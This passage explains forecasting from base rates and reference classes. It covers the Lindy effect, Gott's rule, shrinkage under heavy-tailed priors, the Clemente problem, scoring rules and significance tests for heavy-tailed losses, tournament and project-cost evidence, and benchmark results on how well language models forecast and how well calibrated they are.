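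These exact versions assume that a power law holds from the current age upwards and that we know only the case's age. A looser version, in which the time remaining merely grows with age, needs only a falling *hazard rate*, the rate at which surviving cases end. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) finds that the hazard rate for facts in a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, fell over most of the observed range. Older facts were therefore less likely to go out of date, although the lifetimes didn't follow a power law. A lognormal fitted the lifetimes better than the main alternative.

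Taleb associates the effect with things that grow stronger under stress. Ord shows that it can also come from sorting. Suppose half of all projects have exponentially distributed durations with a mean of 2 months, and the other half have exponentially distributed durations with a mean of 20. A new project has an expected duration of 11 months. If it is still running after 10 months, there is a 99% chance that it is one of the slow ones, and its expected time remaining has risen to 19.8 months. The estimate rises because we have learned which kind of project it probably is, not because the project has changed. It can't rise above 20 months, the mean for the slower group.

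Sorting can produce a Lindy effect even among things that wear out. In Ord's model, the effect can occur when each object's hazard rate grows as any power of its age, provided the objects differ enough and some have rates close to zero. The effect disappears if the hazard rate grows exponentially, as it does for people in later life.

The forum post *Statistics for Lazy People, Part 2* uses an index of 1 as a rule of thumb, so a car that has worked for five years gets a 5/20 = 25% chance of still working at twenty. The post recommends the rule only as a first pass. It suits cars poorly because they wear out and there are good records of how long they last.

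### When only the age is known

In 1969 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He assumed that nothing was special about the time of his visit, so there was a 50% chance that the visit fell in the middle half of the Wall's life. In that case, the Wall would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, argues that this reasoning works only for someone who doesn't know the age. Once we know it, we should rule out shorter durations and keep our other expectations, as we did for the eleventh project. Gott's forecasts match that procedure only if the prior is a power law with an index of 1. When Caves applies Gott's rule to a woman on her fiftieth birthday, it gives her a one in three chance of living past 150.

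Gott's rule has nevertheless done well in tests. He applied it to 44 Broadway plays that were running in 1993, and all 42 that had closed by 2016 did so within his 95% intervals. But those intervals ran from 1/39 of a play's age to 39 times its age, so the test was easy to pass. Ord also shows that if we guess in every year of each person's life that their remaining life will equal their current age, half the guesses will be too low and half too high, whatever the distribution of lifespans. This balance doesn't make the guesses accurate, because they are too low for the young and too high for the old.

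Caves's analysis also clarifies the earlier example of a consultant who arrives on a random day and should expect the project under way to last 39 months in total. The consultant is more likely to find a long project, but a long project is less likely to be at any particular age, in the same proportion, so the two effects cancel once the consultant learns the age. If the project began that morning, the expected total falls to the ordinary average of 10 months.

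### Everyday predictions

In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (2006), Griffiths and Tenenbaum tested whether people adjust their predictions to the shape of the population. They asked 350 undergraduates short questions about familiar quantities, such as the total takings of a film that had made $10 million so far, or the lifespan of a man who was now 18. Each student answered one question about each of five quantities, and different students saw different starting values. They then collected real data, including the takings of 5,302 films, and calculated the best median prediction for each starting value, t.

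| Shape of the population | Examples | Best prediction of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Lifespans, film running times | Near the average at first, then slightly above t |
| Power law | Film takings, poem lengths | A fixed multiple of t |
| Erlang (skewed, with an exponential tail) | Years in Congress, pharaohs' reigns | t plus a fixed amount |

The best prediction of a film's total takings was about 1.5 times what it had made so far, so a film that had made $40 million should end with about $60 million. The same rule would be absurd for lifespans, since it would predict that a 10-year-old will die at 15 and a 75-year-old at 112.

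The students' median answers followed the right kind of rule. Griffiths and Tenenbaum found them indistinguishable from the best predictions for five quantities and close to the best for cake baking times. The answers for pharaohs' reigns had the right pattern but were too high, apparently because students thought a typical reign lasted about 30 years. The researchers dropped a question about marriages because 52% of the students answered "forever".

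These calculations assume that t is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and the total, and they don't give extra weight to longer cases. The two effects that cancelled for the consultant therefore don't cancel here, and the median multiple becomes 2^(1/(a+1)), which is 1.35 instead of 1.7 when a is 1.3. The multiple of 1.5 for films implies an index of about 0.7. If we knew only that a film had passed $40 million, the same index would give a median total of more than $100 million.

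Marcus and Davis (2013) object that the assumption is false for films, which earn most of their money early. *The Dark Knight* earned $158 million in its first three days, so nobody would have heard that it had made $10 million. Most films showing at any moment have already earned most of their total, and Marcus and Davis conclude that the students' predictions were too high. They make a similar objection to asking the students to guess a poem's length from the position of a friend's favourite line, because favourite lines are usually the first or last. They also note that plotting totals makes the fit look better than it is, since students told about a poem's fifth line already know that the poem has at least five lines.

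*Relevant and Robust* (Goodman, Frank and colleagues, 2015) responded to the criticism. Marcus and Davis were unconvinced, arguing in *Still searching for principles* that many different models could fit such tasks and that the theory gives no principled way to choose between them.

Another criticism is that the results are medians across many people. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, simulated people who each remember only two cases, discard any smaller than t, and answer with the smaller of those left, or with t plus 30% if none are left. The medians of these simulated answers fitted the students' answers better than the original model did for six of the eight quantities. The median answer could therefore be accurate even if individual answers are not.

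Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009), in *The Wisdom of Individuals*, tested this by asking 35 people 20 linked questions about each quantity. Each new t was a random point below the person's previous answer. People's answers settled into distributions that often resembled the real ones, whereas someone who remembered only two cases would soon have given the same answer every time. The two-case model fitted slightly better for poems and lifespans, but worse for the other four quantities the researchers could check. People still misjudged the spread of film takings, the best-known heavy-tailed quantity in the study.

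These experiments suggest that people often know whether to add or multiply when a quantity is familiar. But the experiments tested medians, so they provide little evidence about whether people expect the right number of extreme cases. *On Optimality and Human Prediction of Event Duration in Real-Time, Real-World Contexts* (2025) worked out the priors implied by predictions in a live forecasting tournament, but it considered only Poisson distributions, which have thin tails, so the method couldn't have detected a belief in a heavy tail.

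### A noisy measurement

The first fact may instead be an imperfect measurement of the unknown itself. Kahneman and Tversky's procedure for book sales moves such a figure a fixed fraction of the way back to the class average. That is the right method when both the true values and the measurement errors are normal. The best estimate is then

M + w × (x − M), where w = σ² / (σ² + s²).

Here x is the reading, M is the population mean, σ is the standard deviation of the true values, and s is the standard deviation of the errors. This adjustment is called *shrinkage*, and partial pooling applies it to a subgroup's average. If σ and s are equal, the estimate is always halfway between the reading and the mean, however extreme the reading is.

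The result is very different if either distribution has a heavy tail. In the next table, each normal distribution has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The heavy-tailed distribution is a Cauchy, which is symmetric with a tail index of 1, scaled to have the same quartiles as the normal.

| Reading | Both normal | Heavy-tailed true values, normal errors | Normal true values, heavy-tailed errors |
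|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 9.8 | 0.2 |

If only the true values are heavy-tailed, we should accept a reading of 10 almost unchanged, because an extreme case is far more likely than an error that large. If only the errors are heavy-tailed, we should almost ignore the reading, and our estimate should even be lower than for a reading of 2. If both are heavy-tailed with the same scale, the mean estimate is again 5, but the true value is probably close to either 0 or 10.

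### The Clemente problem

In 1970, the baseball player Roberto Clemente had 18 hits in his first 45 at-bats, a batting average of .400. The statisticians Bradley Efron and Carl Morris used the early averages of 18 players, including Clemente, to predict each player's average for the rest of the season. Shrinking the early averages towards the group mean of .265 made the predictions much more accurate overall. But it predicted .290 for Clemente, who hit .346. Efron later called the difficulty of protecting exceptional cases from too much shrinkage the "Clemente problem".

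Pericchi and Pérez (2011), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, blame the normal prior, which moved every player's estimate about four-fifths of the way to the mean on the scale they used. They instead tried a Cauchy prior with the same quartiles.

| | First 45 at-bats | Normal prior | Cauchy prior | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .314 | .346 |
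| Robinson | .378 | .286 | .301 | .298 |
| Howard | .356 | .282 | .291 | .276 |
| Johnstone | .333 | .277 | .282 | .222 |
| Munson | .178 | .245 | .238 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .240 | .226 | .200 |

The Cauchy prior reduced the average squared error across all 18 players by 5%. Pericchi and Pérez conclude that heavy-tailed priors can protect exceptional players and improve the predictions overall. But most of the benefit comes from shrinkage itself, since the normal prior had already reduced the error of the raw averages by 71%.

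The extra 5% also depends entirely on Clemente. The Cauchy prior's predictions were closer for 5 players and further off for 11, and without Clemente its squared error would have been about 6% higher than the normal prior's. Researchers named the problem after him because he turned out to be exceptional, so he isn't a fair test of which prior to use.

Clemente's early average was also weak evidence of his ability. If all 18 players had a true average of .265, there would still be a 46% chance that at least one would hit .400 or better over 45 at-bats. His record from earlier seasons would have been a much better reason to shrink his average less.

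### Extreme case or error?

To judge an extreme reading, a forecaster has to compare how quickly true values and errors become rarer as they get larger. Suppose a clerk records project durations in whole months and mistakenly adds a zero to one record in 1,000. If a new record gives 60 months, the project took either 60 months or 6. Under the exponential prior with a median of 3.5 months, 6 months is about 44,000 times as likely as 60, so the record has a 98% chance of being wrong. Under the Pareto prior with an index of 1.3, 6 months is only about 200 times as likely, and the chance of an error is 17%. A forecaster who assumes a thin tail will tend to dismiss records that could show the assumption is wrong.

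Errors in cost-effectiveness estimates usually multiply the true value, so we should compare the tails of the errors and the true values on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the errors are lognormal with a log-standard deviation, s, of 1. If the true values are lognormal with the same log-standard deviation, we should halve the logarithm of the estimate's ratio to the median. An estimate of 100 times the median then becomes 10 times, and an estimate of 10,000 times becomes 100 times. If the true values instead follow a power law with index a, we should divide every large estimate by e^(as²). With an index of 1.3 this factor is 3.7, which reduces an estimate by almost three-quarters whether it is 100 or 10,000 times the median. Exceptional estimates therefore shrink less under the heavy-tailed prior than under the lognormal one, but they still shrink substantially.

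A second measurement helps most when it doesn't share the first one's sources of error. An extra zero is unlikely to appear in both the project records and the supplier's invoices, so if both give 60 months, the project almost certainly took that long. But two estimates of a health programme that rely on the same flawed trial can agree closely and both be wrong.

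## How well base-rate forecasts perform

Testing whether base rates improve forecasts means comparing the forecasts with what happened. This is fairly simple for yes-or-no questions, which supply most of the evidence. It is harder for heavy-tailed quantities, because the result can depend on a single case.

### Scoring intervals and percentiles

*Coverage* is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. If a forecaster gives 90% intervals for many projects, about 90% of the durations should fall inside them. Coverage doesn't depend on the size of the misses, so an interval that ends at 14 months counts as one miss whether the project takes 15 months or 600. A forecaster could also reach 90% coverage by giving uselessly wide intervals for nine projects out of ten and an impossible interval for the tenth.

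Counting an interval's misses separately on each side is useful when the population is skewed. An interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile should miss 5% of cases on each side. If it misses none below and 10% above, it still covers 90% of cases, as it should, but projects longer than its upper limit are twice as common as the forecaster said.

*Quantile loss* scores a forecast of a single percentile. If the forecast for the percentile τ is q and the outcome is y, the loss is τ × (y − q) when the outcome is higher than the forecast and (1 − τ) × (q − y) when it is lower. For the 90th percentile, this gives the nine-to-one penalty described earlier. Forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting the percentile they believe.

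The *interval score*, which Robert Winkler proposed in 1972, evaluates both ends of an interval together. It is the width of the interval plus a penalty of 2/α for each unit by which the outcome misses it, where α is the share of outcomes that should fall outside the interval. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each month by which the outcome misses the interval adds 20 to the score. The score equals 2/α times the sum of the quantile losses of the two ends.

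*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) applies the interval score to the logarithms of forecasts and outcomes, because otherwise the questions with the largest numbers would dominate the average. On the log scale, missing by a factor of two incurs the same penalty whether the quantity is a few dollars or a few billion.

Suppose one forecaster gives a 90% interval of 1 to 14 months for each of the ten projects in the earlier example, and another gives 1 to 60 months.

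| | 1 to 14 months | 1 to 60 months |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 90% | 100% |
| Average score in months | 105 | 59 |
| Average score in logarithms | 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Average score in months, without the longest project | 13 | 59 |
| Average score in logarithms, without the longest project | 2.6 | 4.1 |

Lower scores are better, so the wider interval has the better score on both scales, but only because of the 60-month project. The penalty for missing that project makes up 88% of the narrower interval's score in months and 52% of its score in logarithms. If the project had taken 600 months, the scores in months would have been almost equal, at 1,185 and 1,139, because both intervals would have missed by so much that their widths hardly mattered. The log scores would still have been clearly different, at 10.2 and 8.7.

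Measuring forecast errors on a log scale makes comparisons between forecasters more stable, but it gives less weight to the largest cases, which matter most to a budget. Someone responsible for a total should also compare the forecast total with the actual total.

### When one case decides the average

For the ten projects, forecasting the mean of 10 months gives a lower average squared error than forecasting the median of 3.5 months, yet the mean is closer to the outcome for only two of the ten. If a test happened not to include the 60-month project, the 3.5-month forecast would do much better, with an average squared error of 14 compared with 44.

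Squaring the errors makes this problem worse because it halves their tail index, a. A squared error exceeds x only when the error itself exceeds √x, which has a probability proportional to x^(−a/2). If errors have the index of 1.3 estimated for IT costs, squared errors have an index of 0.65, so their mean is infinite. Quantile losses keep the index of 1.3, which gives them a finite mean but an infinite variance. Errors measured on a log scale have a much thinner tail.

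The usual test of whether two forecasters are equally accurate is the Diebold–Mariano test, published in 1995. It takes the difference between their losses on each case, divides the average difference by its standard error, and compares the result with a normal distribution. This assumes the differences have a finite variance. In *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing*, Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026) simulated differences whose true average was zero. A test at the 5% level should wrongly reject equal accuracy in 5% of such samples. The table gives the actual rates for samples of 1,000 to 100,000 cases.

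| Tail index of the differences | Extremes equally common on both sides | 90% of extremes on one side |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3–5% | 71–72% |
| 1.3 | 4–6% | 33–36% |
| 1.5 | 5–7% | 16–18% |
| 1.9 | 6–8% | 6–8% |

The test works reasonably well when the extremes are balanced. When they lie mostly on one side, a typical sample contains too few of them to bring its average back to zero. The same sample also gives too small a standard error, so the test finds a difference that doesn't exist, and larger samples barely help.

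Frederiksen and colleagues recommend *subsampling*, which recalculates the test statistic on many shorter stretches of the data and takes the cut-offs from those results instead of the normal distribution. With an index of 1.3, this lowers the false rejection rate to 15% for 1,000 cases and 6% for 100,000. With an index of 1.1, the rates are still 50% and 15%.

They also compared ten methods of forecasting the 5th percentile of daily changes in the South Korean won against the dollar, using 6,333 days of data. Three used only a rolling window of the last 125, 250 or 500 days, in effect a base rate from a recent reference class. Under the standard test, a more elaborate model that tracks the currency's recent volatility appeared better than the other nine methods. When the researchers used subsampling, they could no longer reject the hypothesis that the simple windows were as good as any other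 method. This doesn't prove that the simple windows were as good, since heavy tails also make real differences hard to detect.

### Forecasting tournaments

Yes-or-no forecasts avoid these difficulties because their errors have an upper limit. The standard measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Some researchers add the squared differences for "yes" and "no", which doubles the score.

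The best experimental evidence on human forecasters comes from four tournaments that Tetlock's team entered between 2011 and 2015. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report in *Developing expert political judgment* that the team randomly assigned volunteers either to a control group or to training that took less than an hour. The training taught them to look for comparison classes (or reference classes) and base rates, average independent estimates, and watch for common biases. The volunteers then forecast events such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date. The table gives their average Brier scores on the doubled scale, where lower is better.

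| Tournament | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

The paper's abstract reports an improvement of 6% to 11%, which is a good result for an hour's work, but we can't attribute all of it to comparison classes. In the first tournament, a third group learned to question assumptions, identify causes and imagine best and worst cases, and its scores improved by 11%. The later training combined both approaches and added advice on politics, so its results don't show which part helped.

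Dropouts may also have affected the first result. The analysis included only people who answered more than 30 questions. In the first tournament, 152 untrained forecasters passed this threshold, compared with 119 and 113 in the two trained groups, although the groups had started at about the same size. If the less committed people in the trained groups were more likely to leave, the training would look more effective than it was. Dropouts are less likely to explain the improvement in the second tournament, which was the largest, because similar numbers of trained and untrained forecasters (205 and 194) passed the threshold.

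In the fourth tournament, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of ten principles they had used. They ticked "comparison classes" for only 580 of their 6,714 explanations, but those forecasts had a better average score than the forecasts tagged with any other principle. Chang and colleagues adjusted the scores for the difficulty of each question, so easy questions are unlikely to explain the whole difference. But better forecasters may be more likely to think of comparison classes.

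The boxes people tick afterwards are also a poor guide to how they reasoned. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, instead trained a program to recognise comparison classes in forecasters' explanations. On a question about North Korean missile tests, for example, one forecaster used a comparison class by noting that the last known launch of that kind had been in 2017, while another speculated about Kim Jong Un's wish for attention without using one.

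Among 485 paid online workers in a 2019 tournament, the correlation between using comparison classes and accuracy was 0.18. In Tetlock's four tournaments, which included the superforecasters, it was 0.32, meaning that the use of comparison classes accounts for about 10% of the variation in accuracy. Longer explanations tended to score higher for comparison classes, but length predicted accuracy significantly less well than comparison classes did. The program's ratings correlated at only 0.29 with the boxes that forecasters ticked, which supports the doubts about self-reports.

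These studies provide little evidence about heavy tails. Even when a question concerned a quantity, such as the price of gold, forecasters only had to divide their probability among a few ranges. Once the price reached the top range, any further rise had no effect on their scores.

### Forecasts for real projects

Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 papers on reference class forecasting and describe the results as generally positive, with some important exceptions. Bayram and Al-Jibouri, for example, applied the method to 420 public building projects in Turkey, and its forecasts were closer to the final costs than the original estimates were. The method worked best before the design stage, but once detailed estimates were available, simple regression and another statistical model did better than it. Chadee and colleagues found that the method's median forecast for social housing was closer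 to the final cost than the contract price was.

Many of these tests are easy to pass. If projects in a class usually run over budget, almost any moderate uplift will bring the estimates closer to the final costs. Some comparisons are also weak. Park compared reference class forecasts for British projects with forecasts for American projects made by Monte Carlo simulation, which generates many random outcomes from estimates of individual risks. The reference class forecasts were more accurate, but differences between the two countries could explain that result. Prater, Kirytopoulos and Ma concluded in 2017 that no experimental, statistically validated research had tested the method outside engineering.

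Fridgeirsson studied 110 transport projects in Iceland and found no clear reason to adopt base-rate forecasting. The road authority already based its estimates on its own past data, and they were fairly accurate. If the method works by correcting bias, we should expect it to add little in a case like this.

Themsen followed a large public project in Denmark for several years and found that reference class forecasting did not improve its cost estimates, because the people producing them had their own interests in the result. Other researchers warn that sponsors may submit lower estimates if they know someone will add an uplift later. The new estimates would then no longer be exchangeable with the old ones, and an uplift based on past errors would be too small.

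Lordan-Perret and colleagues compared reference class forecasting with traditional methods for estimating the cost of dismantling nine American nuclear power stations. Traditional methods could do better at moderate levels of confidence, but reference class forecasting tended to do better at high levels, which would be useful for setting a cautious budget. However, nine cases are very few for estimating a high percentile. If the next station is exchangeable with those nine, it has a one in ten chance of costing more than any of them.

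A more accurate cost forecast doesn't guarantee a better decision. Jenkins, Olasehinde-Williams and Baurzhan examined 57 hydropower projects that the World Bank financed. Reference class forecasting would have prevented some loss-making dams, but it would also have blocked dams whose benefits exceeded their costs. Overall, it would not have improved the projects' economic performance.

The choice of percentile can lead a planner to reject worthwhile projects. Suppose ten dams each have an estimated cost of $100 million and expected benefits of $140 million. Seven will cost $100 million and three will cost $200 million, but nobody can tell in advance which. The average cost is $130 million, so building all ten yields a net gain of $100 million. A planner who compared the benefits with the 80th percentile of costs, $200 million, would reject every dam and lose that gain. A high percentile may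 be right for a budget that must not run out, but the decision whether to build should normally use the mean.

### AI forecasters

Results for AI forecasters become outdated quickly because new models appear every few months. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts on four language models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models answered 100 yes-or-no questions about events up to the end of 2024, with average Brier scores of 0.21 to 0.23 on the ordinary scale. Telling a model to start from the historical frequency of similar events improved its score by 0.011, and asking it to think in terms of frequencies improved it by 0.014.

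Neither gain was statistically significant in the main analysis. Both were significant in a simpler analysis, but it treated different models' answers to the same question as independent, which makes chance differences look more reliable than they are. A prompt to reason in Bayesian terms made the scores worse by 0.03. Forecasts made with that prompt were on average 20 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13 for the plain prompt, so overconfidence may partly explain the worse scores. In a second study, which also included the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, combining the two base-rate prompts improved the score by only 0.004.

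Developers often include such instructions anyway. *AlphaBet* (2026) and *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), two systems for forecasting with AI agents, both prompt the agent to establish the base rate for the reference class before considering the details.

Newer language models can beat a very simple base rate. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket without letting them search for information. On questions that resolved after mid-2025, always forecasting the overall share of "yes" outcomes gave a Brier score of about 0.216. Four Claude models, up to Opus 4.6, scored between 0.183 and 0.192. The larger of two older Qwen models did about as well as the base rate, and the smaller did worse.

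This baseline benefited from hindsight, because it used the share of "yes" outcomes among the same questions. But it ignored what each question was about, so a model could beat it just by using the base rate for each kind of event. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) recommends also comparing AI forecasts with those of crowds and superforecasters, which Li and colleagues did not do.

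*OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model can supply the base rate itself. It asked models for priors on 178 statistics, such as the average funding of non-technology companies outside the United States with more than ten employees, and compared them with estimates from small random samples of the real data. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the mean of o4-mini's prior was closer to the truth than the sample estimate. The model dates from 2025.

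| Data | 5 cases | 10 cases | 20 cases | 30 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 37% | 22% | 13% | 9% |
| Company finance | 51% | 51% | 49% | 51% |
| Health | 74% | 60% | 47% | 38% |

For salaries, estimates from just five real cases were usually better than the model's. For company finance, estimates from thirty cases did no better against the model than estimates from five. A heavy tail could explain this, since adding cases improves a sample's average slowly when a few companies have most of the money.

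Most models had average errors no better than those of a five-case sample, and some were significantly worse, even though a model's estimate was often closer than the sample's. A few large errors can outweigh many small successes, as they did for the ten projects. Updating o4-mini's prior on a sample still gave a better estimate than the sample alone in 50% to 82% of comparisons, depending on the data and the sample size.

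These priors described uncertainty about a population's average, not the spread of its members. A prior for one unknown company would need to be much wider, and the study didn't test whether models can provide one.

In April 2026, Qin and Andriushchenko tested how well 11 models forecast individual quantities. The models gave 90% intervals for 1,000 questions that resolved between September 2025 and January 2026, and could search a collection of older news articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best coverage, with 79.1% of its intervals containing the true value, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest, at 61.5%. With 1,000 questions, chance would rarely move the coverage by more than two or three percentage points, so all the models were clearly overconfident.

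When the prompt didn't specify a 90% confidence level, coverage fell from 75% to 68% for GPT-5.4 and from 74% to 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models gave wider intervals when their estimates were less accurate, but not wide enough. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) similarly found that wider intervals generally went with larger errors. In that study, using the same forecasts but choosing the most promising 10% of effects by their 90th percentile instead of their mean would have changed 21% to 40% of the selections, depending on the model.

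Coverage in *QuantSightBench* was worst for very large quantities. Most models covered more than 80% of outcomes between 1 and 10, but fewer than 65% of outcomes above 100,000, and several covered fewer than half. This suggests that models have trouble judging the scale of large numbers, but grouping questions by outcome exaggerates the problem. Even a forecaster who gave the true 5th and 95th percentiles for every project would miss all of the longest 5%. Grouping questions by each model's median forecast, which is available before the outcome, would be a fairer test.
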